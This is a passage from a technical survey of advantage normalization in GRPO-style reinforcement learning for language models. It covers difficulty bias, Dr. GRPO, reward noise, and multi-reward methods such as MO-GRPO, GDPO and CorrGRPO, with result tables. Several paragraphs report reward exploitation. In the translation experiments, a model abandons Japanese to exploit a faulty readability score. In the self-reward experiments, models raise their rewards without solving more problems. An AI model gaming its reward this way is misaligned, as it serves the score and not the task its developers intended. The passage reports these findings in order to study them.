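Engineers commonly use groups of 8 or 16 answers, which limits the weight on very easy or very hard prompts. Davis and Recht's formula gives a prompt the model solves 1% of the time a weight of about 3.7 in groups of 16, compared with 10 in very large groups. In groups of 16, no prompt's weight can exceed √15, or about 3.87, which is about twice the weight of a prompt the model solves half the time. The weight of a very hard prompt stays low because most of its groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing.

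Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of any size. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the right answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is

σ(s₊ − s₋)

When rewards are 0 or 1, a prompt's average policy-gradient update is σ(s₊ − s₋) if the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation σ, and σ²(s₊ − s₋) if it doesn't. Here s₊ and s₋ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. Both multipliers, σ and σ², are largest when half the responses are correct. In groups of 16, the multiplier for an even split is 2.1 times as large as for a group with one failure with the division, and 4.3 times as large without it. The division therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts a larger share of the total update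 than they would otherwise have, but their individual updates are not necessarily larger than those of other prompts.

The chance that all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a prompt that the model solves 5 percent of the time, this is 66 percent in groups of 8. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a prompt needs 69 answers per group to receive 95 percent of the large-group update, whereas a prompt with even odds needs 11. (Their calculation uses a simplified model in which a single parameter controls the success rate.)

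For Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the same formulas predict that 44 percent of groups of 8 would have identical rewards. Dividing by σ would raise the share of the total gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples more prompts to replace them.

### Dr. GRPO and difficulty bias

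Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to this reweighting, which they call a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that reinforcement learning algorithms usually normalize advantages over a whole batch, which divides every question's advantages by the same number. GRPO uses a separate divisor for each question, which unintentionally gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

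Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by σ. The mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, which might seem to break the rule that a baseline can't depend on the action. However, they show that

Rᵢ − R̄ = ((G − 1)/G) × (Rᵢ − the mean of the other rewards)

For each answer, the mean reward of the other answers in its group is a valid baseline because the model samples answers independently. Including the answer's own reward in the mean only multiplies the update by a constant, which is 15/16 in groups of 16. The expected update is then proportional to ∇p, so the objective is again average accuracy.

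Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each answer's contribution by the answer's length. This division makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one, so a model can reduce that penalty by making wrong answers longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. But this is weak evidence about difficulty bias, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once and the division by length is enough to explain the longer answers.

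"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 43.3 percent of the problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The paper compares this model with models that other groups trained, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by σ either.

Giving hard questions more weight can be useful. Bay and Yearick ran GRPO and Dr. GRPO on 6,000 simulated prompts, each with a single adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. An engineer who mainly wants a model to learn to solve new kinds of problems might prefer GRPO's weights, even if they don't maximize average accuracy.

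### Noise in tightly clustered scores

The reweighting carries a further risk when the reward is a graded score. For tasks such as creative writing, engineers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Its scores contain errors, and two equally good answers rarely get exactly the same score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as r = f + ε, where f is the answer's true quality and ε is random error with variance τ². If the errors are independent of quality, then

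σ² ≈ Var(f) + τ²

Suppose the errors in the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, error makes up about 1 percent of the variance in rewards. On another prompt, where the answers are almost equally good and their true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, error makes up about 99 percent. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, gives both sets of advantages a standard deviation of 1, even though the second set is nearly all noise. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages would be about a tenth as large as the first's.

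Many implementations add a constant to σ to prevent division by zero. A large enough constant would reduce the second prompt's influence, much like DreamerV3's lower limit on its divisor. With a constant of 0.1, the second prompt's advantages would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the first prompt's would stay near 0.9.

Li and colleagues tested GRPO with and without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. For open-ended tasks, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring them with a reward model. They also tested their own method, Darling, which multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the others in its group. For mathematics, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with right-or-wrong rewards.

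| Training reward | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 48.74% | 52.57% |
| Quality | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity (Darling) | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 51.64% | 55.15% |
| Quality × diversity (Darling) | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 69.7% | 68.8% |
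| Quality × diversity (Darling) | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 3.35 | 5.49 |
| Right or wrong (mathematics) | Accuracy with one attempt | 23.40% | 23.50% |
| Right or wrong (mathematics) | At least one success in 128 attempts | 53.42% | 53.37% |

The win rates measure how often another language model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. Removing the division improved most results on open-ended tasks, although the error ranges for the quality-only model's two Arena-Hard scores overlap slightly. It made almost no difference on average in mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that the division is helpful or harmless when rewards are reliable, but harmful when scores are noisy and close together.

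These results fit the noise explanation but don't separate it from other causes. The open-ended runs included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, so removing the division also changes the size of the reward term relative to that penalty. A direct test would add known amounts of noise to an accurate reward.

Even accurate scores lose information when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After standardization, both groups have advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the rewards in the first group are ten times as far apart.

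The researchers compared the usual division by each group's standard deviation with a fixed multiplier of 6 for every group. The multiplier is equivalent to dividing by a standard deviation of 1/6 on every prompt, so it enlarges the advantages without changing the prompts' relative weights. With it, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. This diagnostic test measured the training reward, which is not direct evidence that the answers were better by an independent measure.

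### A larger step where the slope is flat

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward's units, so an engineer can replace one reward model with another without adjusting for the difference in scale. It also caps every advantage in a group of G answers at √(G − 1), however extreme the rewards are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that normalizing advantages changes the exact direction of the gradient, but reports that it often improves training.

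In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument for dividing by σ, based on curvature, which measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. An algorithm can safely take longer steps where curvature is low. In a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate near the current parameters is at most proportional to σ. Steps can therefore be longer for prompts with a small σ, and dividing by σ lengthens them.

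The paper then compares guarantees on how quickly training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. GRPO's bound is the plain policy gradient's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ over prompts and training steps, so it is better when that average is below 0.4. For a right-or-wrong reward, σ is below 0.4 when the success rate is under 20 percent or over 80 percent. If the model solved every prompt about half the time, the plain policy gradient would have the better bound. Both bounds are worst-case limits, so a better bound doesn't prove that training will be faster.

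The proof assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, that the algorithm uses the exact gradient, and that learning from one prompt has no effect on any other. Under the last assumption, raising accuracy on one prompt never lowers it on another, so maximizing the arcsine objective also maximizes average accuracy. The proof supports the claim that dividing by σ can speed up learning, but it doesn't address the objection that the division changes which prompts training favours when they compete.

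Ge and colleagues also trained models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with a separate divisor for each prompt than with one divisor for all prompts or with none. The gap appeared in the middle of training, when σ differed between prompts and the prompts' gradients were still nearly perpendicular. Later, the gradients interacted more and the gap stopped growing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

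### One divisor for the batch

Other comparisons also found small or inconsistent differences. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compares normalization within each group, normalization within each minibatch, and no normalization. The choice made no significant difference to evaluation scores or to how much answers lengthened during training. The researchers chose minibatch normalization because of the difficulty bias that others had described.

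In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on easy and hard mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. On the easy problems, the models soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards became very small. Training was then more stable and effective without dividing by the standard deviation. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and removing the division made little difference.

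That test removed division by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which is the same for every prompt. The result therefore shows that a small divisor can make updates too large, a risk that Schaul and colleagues had identified for TD errors. It provides little evidence about difficulty bias, which arises only when prompts have different divisors.

In a second, more direct test of the difference between prompts, Liu, Liu and colleagues subtracted each group's mean but divided by either the group's standard deviation or the batch's. Dividing by the batch's gave higher accuracy at both model sizes. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive changes to the policy. Because every prompt in a batch has the same divisor, the method keeps the relative weights of Dr. GRPO while adjusting the overall size of the update. Their result conflicts with that of Ge and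 colleagues, whose smaller model did better with separate divisors.

A shared divisor, like other pooled statistics, does not correct differences in reward scale between tasks, and neither does Dr. GRPO. GRPO's separate divisor for each prompt removes those differences but brings back the difficulty bias, which gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. Lv and colleagues use one scale for each type of task, which corrects the differences between types without introducing that bias within a type.

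## Several rewards for one language model, 2025–2026

A language model's answer often has to meet several requirements. A translation should be accurate and easy to read, and the solution to a mathematics problem should be correct and reasonably short. Engineers usually score each requirement separately, add the scores and apply GRPO to the total. GRPO scales the total by a single divisor, which doesn't correct differences in scale between the scores.

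From 2025, several research teams proposed standardizing each reward within each group of answers before adding the rewards together, rather than after. This decoupled normalization gives reward k an effective weight of wₖ/σₖ, where wₖ is its assigned weight and σₖ is its standard deviation within the group, so the method can also change which answers the model learns to prefer.

### A reward's correlation with the advantage

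Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage across the answers to one prompt. If the correlation is 1, the advantage rises and falls exactly in step with that reward. They prove that when GRPO is applied to the sum of the rewards, in a very large group,

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σᵢσ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ.

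Their simulation uses two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, so the rewards' correlations with the total are 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, has the same correlations, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change them.

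With MO-GRPO, their version of decoupled normalization, the correlation becomes

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (1 + Zᵢ)/√(K + Y)

where K is the number of rewards, Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. For uncorrelated rewards this is 1/√K, so both rewards in the simulation now have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

Two standardized rewards always have equal influence, which the formula gives as √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. As ρ approaches −1, this influence falls to zero. The rewards then cancel, as in the two-action tie, and the model learns nothing from them.

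Decoupled normalization removes differences in scale, but with three or more rewards, some can still influence the total more than others. For example, one reward might check that a program compiles, another that it runs, and a third might score its style. If the first two always agree and the third is independent of them, the three rewards' correlations with the sum of the normalized rewards are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, because the sum counts the same information twice.

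### Readable translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a network that scores a translation's accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The researchers used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge how often each model's translations were better after training than before.

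| Model | Training | Judge's preference | BLEURT | jReadability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 50.0% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 66.0% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | None | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 53.0% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 69.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 88.8% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
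| Llama | None | 50.0% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama | GRPO | 35.6% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For a sentence about technology and working from home, it produced a short English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. On the test set, the models' readability scores had standard deviations roughly two to four times those of their BLEURT scores, so the theorem predicts that readability would dominate. (Those figures compare different sentences, whereas the theorem concerns answers to the same one.)

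MO-GRPO prevented this, and the judge preferred its translations for every model. The Qwen model's two scores hardly changed, yet the judge preferred its new translations 88.8 percent of the time. Either the translations improved in a way that neither reward measured, or the judge favoured a feature unrelated to quality. The researchers had no human evaluation that could settle which.

A test on translation into Chinese suggests that the larger fault was in the readability score. Without training, 14.7 percent of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7 percent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 percent because normalization reduced the pressure to exploit the faulty score. Adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language corrected the fault, and the shares fell to 1.2 percent with GRPO and 0.6 percent with MO-GRPO. The judge's preference for the GRPO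 model rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0.

Ichihara and colleagues also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This prevented the problem almost as well as MO-GRPO, so they conclude that setting a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. They warn that fixed statistics could make training unstable when the model translates texts from domains with different average rewards.

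Another experiment used two conflicting rewards. One came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed them, to 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers think it is best to stay close to the original model when important rewards conflict. But one would also expect little change if the standardized rewards mostly cancelled out, in which case the training achieved very little.

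### A bandit test without a conflict

A multi-armed bandit is a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Ichihara and colleagues used 50 arms and gave each one a quality μ. Choosing an arm produced three rewards:

R₁ = μ + noise with a standard deviation of 10

R₂ = μ + noise with a standard deviation of 1 − 0.1R₁

R₃ = μ + noise with a standard deviation of 0.1

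GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or failed on R₂ and R₃, while MO-GRPO improved all three rewards. The researchers note that R₂ is negatively correlated with R₁, so the two objectives seem to conflict.

However, the expected values of R₁, R₂ and R₃ are μ, 0.9μ and μ, so on average the three rewards rank the arms identically. The negative correlation comes from the noise. An agent that used only R₃ could still find the arm with the highest total.

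MO-GRPO helps here by reducing noise. For an agent that still chooses arms at random, an increase of 1 in μ raises the plain sum by 2.9, against noise with a standard deviation of about 9.1. After standardization, the same increase raises the sum by about 1.63, against noise of 0.72. The signal-to-noise ratio is seven times as high, so the agent needs about one-fiftieth as many samples to tell two arms apart.

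That benefit depends on the noisiest reward also having the largest variance. If the large variation had reflected real differences between the arms and the small variation had been noise, standardization would have amplified the noise. The test therefore doesn't measure how well MO-GRPO resolves conflicts between objectives.

### GDPO and a group of two answers

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which standardizes each reward the same way MO-GRPO does. They argued for it on the basis of lost information rather than unequal variance.

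Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt, and two rewards each score an answer as 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, GRPO gives the same advantages, even though the better answer earns both rewards instead of one. GDPO gives advantages of ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

In a group of two answers, the answer with the higher score gains 0.71 for each reward and the other loses 0.71, whatever the margin. GDPO therefore distinguishes winning on two rewards from winning on one, but it can't distinguish a narrow win on a graded reward from a wide one.

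GDPO then standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Each group's sums already average to zero, so only the division has an effect. Without the division, adding more rewards would make the updates larger, because the sum of n uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of √n. Every sum in the batch has the same divisor, so ±0.71 and ±1.41 remain distinct after the division. In the researchers' tests, runs without this last step sometimes failed to converge.

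Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish between answers with equal total reward, and give an example with three answers. The answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. But GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first and the standardized values cancel. The claim does hold for some other groups of answers.

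### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call external tools, such as a weather service, in a required format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Each model gave four answers per prompt. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
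|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, although its gain in format was small for the larger model. The variant without division learned to make correct calls but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable.

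The difference in reward scale offers a more specific explanation. Suppose one of the four answers has the right format and all four are equally correct. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the well-formatted answer has an advantage of 0.75. If all four instead have the same format, but one earns 3 for correctness and the others earn −3, the best answer's advantage is 4.5. Division makes both advantages 1.5. So even ordinary GRPO boosts the format reward when only format varies within a group, and removing the division removes that boost. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also kept the settings from an existing GRPO recipe, which may not suit a variant with different update sizes.

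For mathematics, they gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Each reward was 0 or 1, and they sampled 16 answers per problem. The table gives results on AIME 2024, the hardest of their five benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | No training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
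| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods greatly shortened the answers but reduced accuracy somewhat, GDPO by less. With five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest accuracy gap, 6.3 points, was on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it corresponds to about two problems.

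GRPO also became less stable during training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps and its longest answers grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving on both measures.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks and left the share of overlong answers almost unchanged. When a reward for code that runs without errors was added, the two methods' pass rates were within 0.7 points of each other, but GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on every benchmark. On Codeforces, for example, 13.6 percent of GDPO's answers were overlong and 1.8 percent had bugs, compared with 16.9 and 2.5 percent for the other method.

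### Whether more distinct advantages are more faithful

Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce far more than GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of answers or rewards. They argue that this makes the training signal more precise. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to image captioning, where graded rewards score each caption's accuracy, completeness and language. They prove that if the other answers in a group are fixed, GRPO's advantage for an answer depends only on its total reward. Two captions with the same total therefore get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ.

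If the designer wants to maximize the total reward, though, two answers with the same total should get the same advantage. Giving them different advantages adds a preference that isn't in the stated weights. Adding a small random number to every reward would make nearly all the advantages distinct, so a high count of distinct advantages isn't evidence of a better objective.

A group from the mathematics experiment could show what preference GDPO adds. Suppose eight of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is too long. That answer has a total reward of 1, as does each short wrong answer. GRPO gives all nine of them an advantage of −0.88. With decoupled normalization, before the batch division, the results are:

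| Answer | Correctness | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +1.00 | +0.26 | +1.26 |
| Correct but too long | +1.00 | −3.87 | −2.87 |
| Wrong but short | −1.00 | +0.26 | −0.74 |

The correct answer now has a far more negative advantage than the wrong ones, because exceeding the length limit was rare in this group. A designer who gave both rewards a weight of 1 probably didn't intend this.

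The preference reverses on a harder problem. If the only correct answer in the group is too long and half the answers exceed the limit, the correct answer gets +2.87 and each short wrong answer gets +0.74. GDPO gives extra weight to whichever requirement the model rarely fails or rarely meets on a given prompt. This fits the results in mathematics, where GDPO reduced the last few length violations everywhere and improved accuracy most on the hardest benchmark. If this explains the results, the benefit comes from a change in the weights rather than from a more exact version of the original objective.

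The two-answer example identifies a real loss of information in GRPO. An answer that beats its rival by 2 points should produce a larger update than one that wins by 1, but GRPO makes the two updates equal. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the difference, with advantages of ±1 and ±0.5, and keeps the stated weights. But it failed on the format reward, which shows that keeping the stated weights isn't enough when they give one reward very little influence.

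### A lower weight and a conditional reward

In the mathematics experiment, both methods quickly maximized the length reward, and accuracy fell at first. A designer who cares more about correctness might reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with the 7-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, the share of overlong answers on AIME was 2.1 percent at full weight and 2.5, 2.3 and 4.9 percent at the reduced weights. With GDPO, the corresponding shares were 0.2, 1.5, 0.8 and 3.9 percent. Only the lowest weight clearly relaxed the limit, and even then the share stayed far below the model's original 85.6 percent.

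This is the evidence for their claim that weights may not control an easy objective. However, the model trained with GRPO may have followed the weights correctly. With a length weight of 0.25, its weighted score on AIME is 0.533 + 0.25 × 0.951, or about 0.77. The untrained model was slightly more accurate but usually exceeded the length limit, so it scores only 0.59. It would score higher than the trained model only if the length weight were below about 0.026. These figures are only a rough guide because AIME wasn't the training set, but they suggest that even a weight of 0.25 favours giving up a little accuracy for a large reduction in length.

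Their remedy is to grant the length reward only when the answer is also correct. A wrong answer then earns 0 even if it is short, a long correct answer earns 1, and a short correct answer earns 2 when the length reward has full weight. The table shows accuracy, then the share of overlong answers, both averaged over the five benchmarks. Before training, these were 68.0 and 54.2 percent.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
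|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.50 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

With the conditional reward, each reduction in weight led to more overlong answers, as expected, and usually to higher accuracy. GDPO also had the better trade-off between the two. At a weight of 0.25, it was more accurate than GRPO at 0.75 and produced slightly fewer overlong answers.

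The condition doesn't give correctness absolute priority, although Liu and colleagues describe it as forcing the model to maximize the more important reward first. A model that solves 60 percent of the problems with short answers earns an average of 1.2 at full weight, while one that solves 90 percent with long answers earns 0.9. The condition removes the reward for short wrong answers but still allows the model to abandon problems that need a long solution.

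### Rewards that rise and fall together

A conditional length reward depends on correctness, so it tends to rise with the correctness reward. Code rewards often form a longer chain, because a program must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass its tests. *CorrGRPO* proposes keeping the sum of such correlated rewards and changing only the divisor.

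The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, including each part's covariance with itself. GRPO divides by the square root of that sum. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

A = (R − R̄)/√(Σₖₗ ρₖₗ)

The divisor is √K if the K rewards are uncorrelated and K if they are perfectly correlated. If a reward is the same for every answer in the group, the method leaves it out of the divisor.

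The paper's example has three rewards. Two have small variances and a correlation of 0.98. The third is nearly uncorrelated with them and has a much larger variance, accounting for 91 percent of the variance of the total. GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32, so CorrGRPO makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large as GRPO does. Because the ratios between advantages don't change, the third reward still dominates them. CorrGRPO can alter the balance between prompts, but within a group it doesn't equalize the rewards or stop correlated ones from being counted twice. Unlike GDPO, it preserves the stated weights.

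CorrGRPO may increase the relative weight of a weak format reward in a different way. Suppose the correctness score in the tool-calling example is the sum of three rewards that move together, with the same total range of −3 to 3. CorrGRPO divides the correctness advantage of 4.5 by 3, giving 1.5, while the format advantage stays at 0.75, so the ratio between them falls from 6 to 2. The CorrGRPO experiments did split correctness into three parts, for the function's name, the parameters' names and their values. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced completely correct calls for 63.4 percent of the test examples with GRPO and 67.6 percent with CorrGRPO.

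The divisor can also become very small. If a group contains two answers and two rewards rank them in opposite orders, the rewards' correlation is −1 and the correlations add up to zero, leaving only a tiny safety constant in the divisor. For example, the delivery robot's hill and flat routes have total rewards of 10 and 5, so their centred totals of ±2.5 would become very large advantages. Larger groups make an exact cancellation less likely, but the formula has no upper limit on the advantage comparable to GRPO's √(G − 1).

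The researchers compared CorrGRPO with GRPO and GDPO on code, using seven rewards and models of four sizes. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate at every size, with 51.5 percent for the largest model, compared with 48.9 for GDPO and 47.3 for GRPO. They also describe RDPO, another 2026 method, which transforms the rewards to remove their shared variation before adding them. Unlike CorrGRPO's change to the divisor, this addresses double counting directly.

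### When the model supplies its own rewards

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, tested decoupled normalization on two rewards computed without correct answers. They sampled seven solutions to each math problem. One reward was the share of those solutions that reached the same final answer, and the other measured how confident the model was in each token it wrote.

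The agreement reward lies between 0 and 1, while the scale of the confidence reward depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Adding the rewards before normalizing them lowered accuracy, and the confidence reward outweighed the agreement reward in each token's gradient by roughly a factor of ten. Normalizing the rewards separately corrected this imbalance, in line with MO-GRPO's theorem.

Decoupling didn't make training stable, however. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the agreement reward alone, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8 percent to zero between steps 120 and 140. With the confidence reward alone, its answers became short and repetitive, and accuracy also ended near zero. With both rewards normalized separately, accuracy stayed between 65 and 73 percent through step 200, but fell to 56.6 percent by step 240 and 1.1 percent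 by step 260.

A model can increase both rewards without solving more problems, however the rewards are scaled. Decoupling may contribute to this late in training, because once all seven solutions agree, only confidence still varies, and the division magnifies the remaining differences.

Joarder and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a penalty on changes to the 2 percent of tokens that contributed most to the model's growing certainty. At step 340, the model trained with this penalty still had 88.9 percent of its best GSM8K accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact step at which a model collapsed is not reliable, but the failures were large and occurred in models of several sizes.

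### GDPO in other researchers' tests

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, science questions, and a pair of rewards for helpfulness and safety. The table combines these results with those from the code experiments in *CorrGRPO*. Both groups tested GDPO as a competitor to their own method.

| Test | Model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
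|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, correct format | Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 93.8% |
| Tool calls, strict accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | 27.8% | 36.4% |
| Tool calls, benchmark's accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Science, combined score | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Science, combined score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Science, combined score | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| Helpfulness and safety, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.26 | 3.20 |
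| Code, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Code, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code, average pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO most clearly outperformed GRPO on the format of tool calls, where Liu and colleagues had also found it better. In most other tests, the two performed about equally. This suggests that decoupling isn't a general improvement, and that it helps most when summing the rewards leaves an important one with little influence.

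Liang and colleagues may not have tested GDPO exactly as its inventors defined it. Their formula applies the final normalization within each group, not across the batch. If their code did the same, it removed the distinction between scoring higher on one reward and scoring higher on two, because both would again give advantages of ±0.71 in a group of two.

They also varied the number of rewards in the tool-calling task. When they added format and length rewards to the correctness reward, correctness fell clearly under GDPO. It stayed fairly stable under GRPO, but GRPO improved format and length much less than their own method did. MO-GRPO's theorem predicts a shift like the one under GDPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the correlation between correctness and the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71 with a second reward and to 0.58 with a third. Under decoupled normalization,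 each added reward, even for a minor requirement, has as much influence as the others unless the engineer gives it a smaller weight.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argued in July 2026 that GDPO is still a form of "implicit reward weighting". It combines the rewards into one advantage before each update, so conflicting rewards still compete within that update. The algebra supports calling it reward weighting, since the effective weights are wₖ/σₖ. Experiments would be needed to show whether the competition is harmful, and a single policy has to compromise between conflicting rewards somewhere.

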